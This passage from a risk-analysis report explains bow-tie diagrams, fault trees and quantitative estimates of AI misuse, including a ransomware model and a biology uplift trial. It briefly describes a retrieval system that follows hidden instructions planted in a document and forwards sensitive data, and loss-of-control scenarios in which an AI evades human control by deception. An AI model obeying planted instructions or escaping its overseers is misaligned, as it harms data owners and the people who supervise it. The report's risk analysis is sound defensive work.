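| Right | locked records | night-time alarm, backups |
| Right | late or wrong treatment | night-time alarm, backups, paper procedures |
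| Right | published records | night-time alarm, encryption |

The barriers on the left are preventive and those on the right are mitigating. The hazard usually sits above the central event. If the developer retrained the model so that it could no longer exploit software, this upstream measure would affect both of the first two lines but not the third.

Analysts can check the bow-tie against the fault tree. Every barrier on the left of the bow-tie should correspond to a condition in some minimal cut set. If one doesn't, either the tree is missing a route or the barrier isn't stopping anything.

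It also helps to write out at least one pathway in full. Touzet and colleagues say a well-formed scenario needs the hazard or threat that starts it, the conditions that already hold, the steps in causal order, the points where barriers may hold or fail, and the final harm. In the example, the pathway might go like this. The model can write working attack code, and the hospital hasn't updated its records server since spring. A criminal passes the account check with false papers and splits the request into harmless-looking pieces, which the filter misses. On a Friday night, the criminal takes over the server, and the alarm goes off in an empty office. The criminal also locks the backups, which are on the same network, and the hospital postpones operations for three weeks.

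Writing out the pathway often reveals a detail that was hard to see in the diagram. Here, the alarm worked but nobody was there to hear it, so a better alarm wouldn't help.

### Starting from capabilities or from outcomes

To decide which pathways to draw, the analyst can start with a capability and ask what people could do with it, or start with a disaster and ask how it could come about. Effective threat modelling typically combines the two, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an account of practice among large AI developers by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

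Analysts who start from outcomes take a broad context, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and narrow it to specific outcomes where an attacker would find AI useful. Frontier Model Forum gives two examples: people with low or moderate skill making known chemical weapons, and highly skilled people developing new biological ones. The finished scenario specifies the attacker's tasks, the model capabilities that would help with them, and any other tools required.

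For the hospital, working back from the outcome shows how much AI matters relative to other causes. An analyst who starts with patients getting the wrong treatment finds floods, staff shortages and failed updates as well as break-ins, and only some of the break-ins involve the model. But people who work this way tend to start from disasters they have already heard of. An analyst who starts from the model's capabilities may notice less obvious targets, such as the firm that maintains software for forty hospitals. However, a general capability can be misused in so many ways that the analyst has no obvious place to stop listing them.

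Wisakanto and colleagues offer a way to keep that list manageable. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents, and organise AI hazards around four kinds of "aspect":

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access
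- impact domains, the parts of people's lives, society or nature where harm occurs

Pathways start in the first three categories and end in the fourth. Below these categories are four more levels of detail, down to individual hazards, which assessors add to for their own system. The framework favours breadth over depth, on the reasoning that asking the right question often matters more than the quality of the answer.

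Assessors then examine each aspect using what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis. They imagine that one aspect has reached the highest level plausible for the system while the others stay fixed, and look for harms that become possible. In the running example, raising the model's skill at exploiting software might let it find flaws that no supplier knows about, so keeping software up to date would no longer stop the attacker. If the affordances rise instead, for example because the developer gives the model unsupervised internet access, the model might carry out a break-in with no criminal involved. That pathway needs its own line on the left of the bow-tie, and an account check would not stop it.

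Some harms occur only when more than one aspect changes, so assessors also look at aspects in pairs. They consider failures of competence too. A model could damage the hospital by succeeding at an attack, or by accidentally deleting records while testing the server for its owner.

Wisakanto and colleagues trace one case from start to finish. A system can add outside documents to its store of knowledge. A malicious actor plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system stores it. Later, while answering a routine query, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards sensitive data to someone who shouldn't have it. The resulting harm is a breach of confidentiality. They use "hazard" for both the possibility of planting the document, near the start of the pathway, and the forwarding of the data, near the end. In this report, the forwarding is the event. Their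 scheme has no fixed central event, so an analyst must choose one before separating preventive barriers from mitigating ones.

### Pathways for six catastrophic risks

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence for each of six commonly discussed dangers. Where the source is a model's capability, Chin also treats that capability as the hazard.

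| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | model with capabilities in these fields | release of a dangerous agent | mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | model with offensive cyber capabilities | a cyberattack | damage to critical infrastructure, broken supply chains, international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | superintelligent AI | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | human extinction |
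| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental | energy-intensive data centres | growing use of carbon-intensive energy | environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | unstable relations between states | could be almost anything | war |

The method works best for the first risk, because the release of a pathogen has a date and different measures apply before and after it. The cyber row needs to be more precise, since "a cyberattack" could mean an attempted attack or a successful one. The victim's defences are mitigating barriers if the event is the attempt, but preventive barriers if it is the success.

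For sudden loss of control, Chin draws on a fictional scenario and places the event late, when the AI is already making weapons. Touzet and colleagues place it earlier in their own bow-tie diagram, when humans lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The earlier placement is better for planning because it leaves room on the right side of the diagram for a shutdown after humans lose control but before the AI starts making weapons.

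The event is hard to identify in the last three rows. Chin acknowledges that environmental harm builds up continuously, with no single triggering event, and that minor, unexpected triggers could start a war. Gradual loss of control is more puzzling, because Chin describes it as many small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, but lists the displacement of labour as the event. By that description, displacement should be listed as a cause, and the critical event is missing.

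Chin's historical parallel, the "flash crash" of May 2010, illustrates this. US share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in value. The crash was a single event, but traders had spent years handing their work to fast algorithms. A bow-tie centred on the crash would put that handover on the left, among the causes. A bow-tie is the wrong tool when there is no such central event, as with carbon emissions.

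### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights that can spread widely. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*). A Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties, and Touzet and colleagues report that it explicitly calls on them to carry out systemic risk modelling.

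The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, defined risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk from a model might materialise, as Chin quotes it. The drafters avoided the term "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

The draft's definition doesn't require a particular kind of diagram. A bow-tie diagram would satisfy it if its lines describe how harm would happen, and so would a written scenario with the same steps.

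### Common mistakes

Gipiškis and colleagues briefly sketch a bow-tie in a long catalogue of risk measures, and it contains several mistakes that are easy to make. The hazard is a model that can produce harmful outputs, and the event is the model giving information on how to create dangerous bioweapons. The causes include dangerous training data and a lack of fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a model's behaviour before deployment. The consequences include someone making and using such a weapon. The preventive barriers are filtering the training data and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The "reactive" barriers, which should act after the event, are checks on customers' identities and censoring of the model's outputs.

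Both reactive barriers appear to be on the wrong side, because an identity check acts before the user gets an answer and censoring stops the answer from arriving. The censoring could stay on the right if the event were the model composing the text rather than the user receiving it. The identity check could stay if its purpose were to trace the culprit afterwards. Gipiškis and colleagues specify neither. One way to find a misplaced barrier is to ask whether it could still help once the event has happened. A laboratory that refuses a suspicious order for DNA could still help, and so could a stock of vaccine.

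The data filter changes what the model knows, so it is an upstream measure and is on the correct side. Red teaming is not a barrier, because finding a weakness stops nobody until someone fixes it. Barrier names like "test", "review" or "assess" are a sign of this mistake. "Lack of fine-tuning" is a missing barrier listed as a cause. Boxes that begin with "lack of" or "no" usually have this fault, and they tend to hide the real cause. Here the real cause is a person who wants a weapon and asks for help, which the sketch omits.

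The event is also too early, for the same reason that "the model answers a question" was too early in the hospital example. In the 2025 paper, Chin, who co-wrote the catalogue, moved it to the release of a biological agent. That makes the data filter, identity check and censoring all preventive and leaves the right-hand side for measures that limit an outbreak.

The bow-tie by Touzet and colleagues has a misplaced barrier too. It lists human oversight among measures to limit the damage after humans have lost effective control of an AI agent, although oversight is part of what they would have lost. One of its consequences, "AI pursues its own goals", seems more like a cause. When an entry could fit equally well on either side of the event, the analyst probably hasn't defined the event precisely enough.

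Leaving out brackets when combining AND and OR gates can change what a fault tree means. Touzet and colleagues also outline a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its conditions are that AI produces convincing fakes AND human overseers fail to detect them OR targeted delivery reaches persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplify the content. AND normally applies before OR, so amplification would be enough to destabilise the election without any fakes. Touzet and colleagues presumably meant that the fakes must exist, escape detection and then spread in one of two ways. Analysts can catch this kind of error quickly by reading each minimal cut set aloud as a complete explanation of the event.

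Another mistake is to count barriers as separate when they can fail together. In the hospital example, suppose the developer reasonably gives trusted security firms a looser request filter because they need the model for defence. An attacker who steals one such firm's password then gets past both the account check and the filter, so the route needs two failures, the stolen password and the flaw in the server, rather than three. A single password, employee or power supply that several barriers depend on is a sign of this problem.

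### What developers put in their bow-ties

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who were building AI agents for users. Each developer completed a bow-tie diagram for one risk their team had tried to reduce, filling in the causes, the consequences and the controls on either side.

The most common controls restricted what the agent could do or checked its work. Fifteen developers limited the agent's adaptability, for example with predefined workflows, and 14 added steps to validate its actions. Eleven filtered the data going in or out, and nine controlled which data and tools the agent could use. Most of these controls act before anything goes wrong. Developers also used some mitigating controls, such as designing actions so that "whatever the agent does can be undone", as one developer put it.

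Many of the controls removed the qualities that made the agents useful, and developers had no reliable way to assess whether their controls worked. A bow-tie diagram doesn't show either problem, because a barrier looks the same in it regardless of whether the barrier works or how much usefulness it takes away.

In the wider interviews, developers paid most attention to risks close to the product, such as unreliable results or lost customers, and less to distant ones, such as job displacement. If they draw bow-tie diagrams with the same focus, the right-hand side will end at the company's own losses. An analyst can spot this by checking whether the people harmed include anyone outside the company.

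All the participants worked for one large company with its own AI ethics board, and they chose risks they had already tried to reduce. The three researchers who coded the interviews were IBM employees at the time, though colleagues from outside the company helped develop the themes. The counts show what these developers mentioned, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

Fifteen of the 35 described having limited ownership of risks that arose in other teams' components or seemed outside their job. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that built the tool, so the developer's own team had to look for a workaround. A bow-tie should therefore list who is responsible for keeping each barrier working.

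## Estimating likelihood and severity along a pathway

A bow-tie diagram shows how a hazard could lead to harm, but not how often that would happen or how bad it would be. To estimate this for one pathway, an analyst multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each step succeeds, and then by the loss when they all do:

expected loss per year = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × L

N is the number of attempts in a year, and L is the average loss from a successful attempt. Each p is the probability that its step succeeds, given that all earlier steps have succeeded.

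All the numbers for the invented model in this section are made up. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into a certain kind of organisation. Without the model, 2% of attempts succeed, resulting in 20 break-ins. With the model, and no safeguards on it, 5% succeed, resulting in 50. If each break-in costs $1 million, the expected loss rises from $20 million to $50 million a year. Only the $30 million increase is due to the model, since the other $20 million would be lost without it.

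Estimates of added harm are often much less certain than the figures that go into them. The analyst would not know the 5% success rate exactly. If it could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, there would be between 30 and 80 break-ins, and the model would add between 10 and 60 of them. The highest success rate is less than three times the lowest, but the highest number of added break-ins is six times the lowest, because the analyst subtracts the 20 break-ins expected without the model from both 30 and 80.

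The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't attract new attackers. If easier break-ins led to more attempts, say 1,500, there would be 75 break-ins at the same 5% success rate. The model would then have added 55, nearly twice the earlier estimate.

### Why a capability score is only an input

A developer might know that its model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. Splitting the success rate into steps helps show where that score belongs in the calculation.

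| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds a flaw within reach | 50% | 50% |
| Attacker has working code for that flaw | 20% | 50% |
| Attacker takes control before anyone stops them | 20% | 20% |
| All three | 2% | 5% |

The benchmark score is evidence only for the middle row. Somebody still has to judge how likely a model that solves 60% of benchmark tasks is to produce the code a criminal needs for one particular server. If a later version of the model always supplied working code, the middle row would rise to 100% and the overall success rate to 10%, or 100 break-ins a year. Further improvement in the score could not raise the success rate unless the model also helped with the other two steps.

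If criminals could already buy working code half the time, the middle row would be 50% in both columns, and the same score would correspond to no added harm.

Splitting the pathway into steps also shows which tests are worth running. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who must work through a large codebase. If hardly anyone manages this step without AI, it is a bottleneck, and testing that skill is more informative than testing something attackers already do easily.

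### Steps that depend on each other

The most common mistake with the formula is to multiply probabilities as if the steps were independent. Suppose half of all organisations are careful and half are careless. An attack has two steps, and each succeeds 10% of the time against a careful organisation and 90% of the time against a careless one. If the steps are independent within each group, the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time against careful organisations and 81% of the time against careless ones, or 41% overall. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives 25%, which is too low.

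The probability that both steps succeed is 41%, the average of 81% against careless organisations and 1% against careful ones. Multiplying the two steps' average success rates, 50% each, gives only 25%, because it ignores that attackers who get past the first step are mostly inside careless organisations, where the second step is easy. Their chance of success at the second step is 82%, and 50% × 82% gives 41%. With three such steps, multiplying the averages gives 12.5%, while the correct probability is 36.5%.

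Dependence can also make the shortcut's figure too high, as when the first step sets off an alarm that makes the later ones harder. Ignoring dependence is also a mistake when barriers share a weakness. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this kind of dependence.

### Where the numbers come from

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires. AI has few such records, so early estimates must rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses this method to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

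In a typical structured expert elicitation, each expert first works alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and make a second set of estimates in private. Writing down estimates before the discussion makes it harder for the most confident speaker to sway the others.

Elicitation produces a range for every factor, and these ranges must be combined. In the invented example, the number of attempts might range from 500 to 2,000 and the average loss from $200,000 to $5 million, while the success rate with the model still ranges from 3% to 8%. Multiplying all the low values gives an added loss of $1 million a year, and multiplying all the high values gives $600 million. Either could be true, but it would be surprising if every guess were wrong in the same direction.

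Monte Carlo simulation estimates the range of losses a pathway could produce when the factors along it are uncertain. A computer picks a value for each factor, choosing likely values more often than unlikely ones, and multiplies them. After thousands of runs, the analyst can read off the average result, or the loss that only one run in twenty exceeds. If the program picks each value independently when the factors are correlated, the spread of results will be wrong.

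Simulation also corrects the less obvious error of treating the product of the best guesses as the average. A common rule estimates the mean from three guesses as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. For a loss that is most likely $1 million but could range from $200,000 to $5 million, the rule gives a mean of about $1.5 million, because the loss can exceed the best guess by much more than it can fall short of it.

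A Bayesian network is a diagram of boxes and arrows in which the probabilities in each box depend on the boxes that point to it. In the two-step attack above, a box for how careful the organisation is would point to both steps. Once the first step has succeeded, the chance that the organisation is careless rises from 50% to 90%, which raises the chance that the second step succeeds. The network represents this dependence only if the analyst draws both arrows.

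### SaferAI's model of a ransomware attack

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and their collaborators have used all three techniques together. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-aided attacks, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. They publish the most detail on their model of attacks by groups of about ten experienced criminals on firms with 75 to 250 employees. The criminals get in through a software flaw, copy the firm's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

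Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. They started from roughly 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger gang. They assumed that 200 of these are groups of the right size and that 40% of those attack firms of this size. They then kept the 40% that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that get in through a software flaw. This left about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimated that each group makes 200 attempts per year.

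The steps came from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and each step had a probability conditional on the one before.

| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Get in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
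| Collect the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep in contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |
| All nine | 6.4% | |

No single step is very hard, but only about 6.4% of attempts get through all of them. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this and the ransom for $165,000, an average that includes the roughly 70% of victims who don't pay. If 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, and each success costs about $0.8 million, the expected loss is about $102 million a year.

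Murray and colleagues checked the model against reported ransom payments. If every ransomware affiliate earned as much per person as the groups in the model, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. A firm that tracks cryptocurrency payments reported $813 million for 2024. The check is loose because it leaves out recovery costs, which are much larger than ransoms, but a badly wrong model would probably have failed it.

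The researchers next examined how AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. Experts then estimated each factor, assuming attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. In the resulting Bayesian network, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors, so a better AI system can change several steps at once, as well as the number of attackers and the damage they do.

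Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, provided the estimates for the ransomware model. The work was slow because each person made up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five kinds of security specialist. They then ran Monte Carlo simulations, drawing all the values in each run from the same expert so that if one expert was pessimistic about several steps, those estimates were used together.

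Expected losses with the best AI systems of October 2025 were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and losses from amateur phishing rose most. Losses rose further when the researchers assumed an AI system that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increases. The researchers distinguish "efficacy uplift", the ratio of success rates with and without AI, from "volume uplift", the ratio of the numbers of attacks with and without AI. In the invented example, the efficacy uplift is 2.5 and the volume uplift is 1, because the number of attempts stays at 1,000.

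In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce expected losses. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes. These results are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

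The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts expected a much larger rise in total ransomware losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group is nearer the truth. The human experts also made some odd judgements, with one giving a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline and another giving the same answer however capable the AI was.

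These estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware against smaller firms with the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of the yearly loss run from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th, nearly 200 times as much. The $102 million baseline was calculated by multiplying best guesses, so it can't be compared directly with the simulated figures. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they think the models can help rank risks.

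They also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system and that defenders don't respond with better defences. Their results therefore correspond to the unguarded 5% in the invented example. They suggest that a later version could multiply these results by the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards.

### Measuring uplift on one link

SaferAI's model relies on judgement to estimate uplift. Uplift studies measure it directly by comparing people with and without AI. These studies are expensive, and some are impossible because researchers cannot recruit a state's best hackers to attack real targets.

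*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no instruction beyond safety and AI training. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

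The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result doesn't show that AI made no difference. It is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half, as in the invented hacking example. With so few people finishing in either group, the study could detect only a very large effect.

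Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had registered in advance.

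The trial also illustrates why benchmark scores are a poor substitute for measured uplift. AI models have outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, but in the trial they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

An analyst modelling a biological attack could use the trial to estimate the chance that a novice can complete one step, the laboratory work. The trial does not show whether anyone wants to carry out an attack, whether they could get dangerous materials, or how far a pathogen would spread. The simulation should use the whole interval, not just the 1.42.

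Applying the 1.42 separately to each of the three core tasks would also be a mistake. That would give an uplift of nearly 2.9, but the estimated uplift for completing all three in the same statistical analysis was 1.32. One likely reason is that someone who is good at the first task tends to be good at the next, with or without AI.

The participants used models from mid-2025. More recent models may help novices more, and people may have become better at using models, so the trial doesn't establish how much uplift a model released today would provide.

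### Rare, very large losses

The formula uses an average loss, which can hide the rare, very large losses that matter most. Fifty break-ins at $1 million each cost $50 million, and so do 49 break-ins at $100,000 each plus one at $45.1 million. Organisations can budget for steady losses of $1 million, but a single loss of $45.1 million might close a hospital.

Insurers therefore treat the loss from each event as uncertain as well as the number of events. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, set out a simple version of their approach, in which the total loss over a period is

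X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the random number of events and each Z is the random loss from one of them. If the number of events doesn't affect the size of each loss, the average of X is the average number of events times the average loss, as in the formula at the start of this section. The analyst can also calculate the chance that X exceeds some limit, such as the largest loss the victims could survive. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer this figure to an average. They concede that experts find it hard to judge extreme losses intuitively, and that a few catastrophic attacks may account for much of the expected harm.

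Some losses shouldn't be measured in dollars. For simplicity, SaferAI counts all harm in its models as economic damage, even though an attack on a power grid could kill people. An analyst can instead record deaths, injuries and financial losses separately and leave the comparison to whoever makes the decision.

### Do the numbers give false confidence?

Many people distrust such estimates. The most fundamental objection is that a probability requires a list of possible outcomes, which nobody has for advanced AI. Carpenter and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where a new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to count the cases. With AI, the worst harm may be one that no analyst has imagined, and then "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning". People also tend to assume that the future holds nothing worse than the past. A single total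 can make a partial list look complete. The invented $30 million, for example, leaves out break-ins by an AI agent acting without any criminal involved.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a different charge of false confidence. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but were writing in a personal capacity, reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated December 2023 to March 2025. They object to the absence of numbers. According to them, none of the five companies said how much remaining risk it would accept or had a process for estimating probabilities. They argue that the companies listed the dangers they could identify and, in effect, treated the rest as small enough to ignore.

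One of their examples is Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive AI, which the company left out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Yet the same framework called for a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that companies should still estimate a poorly understood risk, but with a wider range. They want companies to publish figures for known and unknown risks, even if some are guesses, and to revise them. They expect honest figures to discredit the companies' plans, because they believe superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. But their argument for publishing doesn't depend on that belief, and someone who thinks the risk is tiny has just as much reason to want the figures published.

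A company that releases a model has already judged the added harm acceptable, whether or not it wrote down an estimate. The best argument for writing down numerical estimates is that other people can correct them. In SaferAI's published calculations, for example, Murray and colleagues treated a reported average ransom of $106,000 as a median and scaled it up to a mean of $550,000. A reader who disagrees can use $106,000 as the mean instead and see that the yearly total falls by about a sixth, so the disagreement matters little.

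A more important assumption is that about 10% of attempts succeed. They used it to derive an estimate of 350 attempts a year from known successes, and that estimate is one of the figures behind their 200. At their final success rate of 6.4%, the same calculation gives nearly 550. Nobody could have found either point if they had simply called the risk "moderate".

This argument only partly addresses the objection from Carpenter and colleagues, because correcting the numbers does not supply a missing pathway. They still favor estimation, and propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, that insurance specialists separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be, and that both groups keep repeating the exercise. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a radioactive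 car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind from the southwest. They did not have to estimate how likely the bomb was.

Wisakanto and colleagues take a middle position, proposing that assessors choose broad bands, each perhaps ten times the one below, and write down the assumptions behind each choice. In the invented example, the added loss of $10 million to $60 million a year fits within a single band from $10 million to $100 million. That band is less likely to mislead readers than a single figure of $30 million, and it is still precise enough for them to dispute.

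The objection is convincing against any single figure for "the risk from AI", but much weaker against a range for one named pathway, especially if the analyst only wants to compare options. The invented model multiplies break-ins by 2.5, and a measure that halves the success rate halves the losses, whether criminals make 500 or 2,000 attempts a year. Deciding whether to release the model is harder, because the absolute size of the harm matters. That depends on the number of attempts and the loss from each break-in, which are often the least certain figures in the calculation.

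## Deciding what to do about a hazard that is also useful

Safety engineers have a standard order for dealing with a hazard, starting with eliminating it. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance on workplace hazards from the US public health agency, ranks five kinds of action from most to least effective: eliminate the hazard, substitute something safer, block it from reaching workers, change how people work, and give them protective equipment. Elimination ranks first because it leaves no hazard for workers to come into contact with. One of its examples is changing a process so that nobody needs a sharp tool.

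This order works well when the hazard is incidental to what people want. A print shop can print its pages with plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink. A knife maker can't remove the sharp edge without removing what customers are paying for. The developer of the invented model has the same problem. A hospital's maintenance team and a criminal both want the model for its skill at exploiting software, and removing the skill takes it away from both.

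ISO/IEC Guide 51 leaves some room for products like these. It calls for guards wherever inherently safe design can't reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, but the word "reasonably" leaves most of the decision open. How much risk is tolerable depends partly on cost and on whether the product suits its purpose. The guide also warns that a measure against one risk should not create another intolerable one, which could happen if defenders lost the model they use to find their own flaws.

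### What "dual-use" means

In US export rules, "dual-use" describes items with both commercial and military uses, including uses in spreading weapons. Writers on AI more often use the broader sense introduced earlier, which covers anything with both beneficial and harmful uses. The export definition fits the invented model poorly because neither the hospital nor the criminal is military.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used the term "dual-use foundation model" but described these models' capabilities only by their dangers. It listed high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A capability could meet that description without being useful. An official using such a list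 has nowhere to record what people would lose if a developer removed the capability.

### Three cases

How much is lost depends on who would miss the capability.

Some capabilities, such as generating sexual abuse images of children, have no legitimate use, so the usual order applies and the developer should aim to eliminate them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists such images among the harms that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have already caused. Elimination can still be hard. Rescorla (2026), in the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that illicit content of this kind is "qualitatively similar" to what models produce for legitimate users. A model can therefore have the ability without anyone having trained it for that purpose.

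In other cases the developer may be able to separate the useful part from the dangerous part. Most people who ask a model about viruses are studying, treating patients or doing research, and they don't need the small body of knowledge that would help someone turn a virus into a weapon. Removing only that knowledge would preserve most of the benefit, but the separation is unlikely to be perfect. Bernardi and colleagues use virology to illustrate what they call the "Use-Misuse Tradeoff", in which making a model forget the subject, or filtering requests about it, could make bioterrorism less likely but may also hinder students and scientists. The few researchers who need the dangerous knowledge might get it from a separate model with stricter access.

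Finding software flaws is the clearest example of a skill that is both useful and hazardous. Rescorla reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with the help of Anthropic's Mythos model. Mozilla could use the list to repair the browser, but an attacker could have used it to break into people's computers. The skill can't be limited to finding flaws that somebody intends to fix.

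A developer can tell these cases apart by asking who would object if the capability were removed. For the abuse images, nobody with a legitimate purpose would. For weapons-related virology, it would be a small group of researchers whom the developer could probably identify. For finding flaws, it would include many of the organisations the removal was meant to protect. The answer may change over time, for example if vaccine designers came to depend on the part of virology the developer had planned to remove.

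### The argument for downstream safeguards

When the same skill serves both ends, the argument for keeping it and controlling its use has five premises:

1. The capability is a source of harm.
2. It is also a source of benefit.
3. Nobody can cleanly separate the harmful part from the beneficial part inside the model.
4. Others will soon have the capability.
5. Safeguards further down the pathway can carry the load.

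The conclusion that a developer should keep a hazardous capability and rely on downstream safeguards depends on four conditions. The capability must be useful, or the developer could simply remove it. The benefit must be inseparable from the harm, or the developer could remove only the harmful part. Others must be going to acquire the capability anyway, because otherwise removing it would protect people for much longer. The safeguards must also work, because otherwise keeping the capability means accepting the harm.

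The last two premises are in tension, because an attacker who can get an equally capable model elsewhere doesn't need to pass the developer's account check or request filter. The sooner others have the capability, the less the developer's safeguards can do, and the more the hospital has to rely on its own defences, such as software updates and backups. Rescorla thinks guardrails on models that companies host themselves are modestly effective, but that sophisticated attackers can turn to open-weight models, so policy has to focus on the effects of misuse.

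The premises about separation, other developers and safeguards have to be tested against evidence about data filtering, the spread of AI capabilities and layered defences, which comes later in this report. The premises about harm and benefit need testing first.

### Is the capability a source of harm?

A capability counts as a source of harm here if it makes harm more likely or more severe. The evidence that software exploitation meets this test is fairly strong. Rescorla cites research in which AI agents carried out attacks and found new flaws, and agents compromised a real company's servers in the Hugging Face break-in.

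How much a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction depends on the weapon. Rescorla asks whether people are held back by a lack of knowledge, and how much of that knowledge a model can supply. In one past experiment, two physicists with doctorates designed plausible nuclear weapons using only published sources, so lack of knowledge seems to be a smaller obstacle to building one than obtaining nuclear material. Many ingredients of chemical and biological weapons are easy to obtain, but the laboratory work is difficult and sometimes dangerous, so a model could help more. The trial by Hong and colleagues left open whether the AI models of mid-2025 helped novices much or at all.

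In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to calling bioterrorism an AI risk. Information about bioweapons is widely available online, so they consider it no more an AI risk than an internet risk. They add that restricting access to dangerous materials protects people whether or not the terrorist used AI. Their argument about uplift is convincing for a model that only repeats what a search engine would find, but less convincing for one that does work the attacker couldn't do, such as writing code to exploit a newly discovered software flaw.

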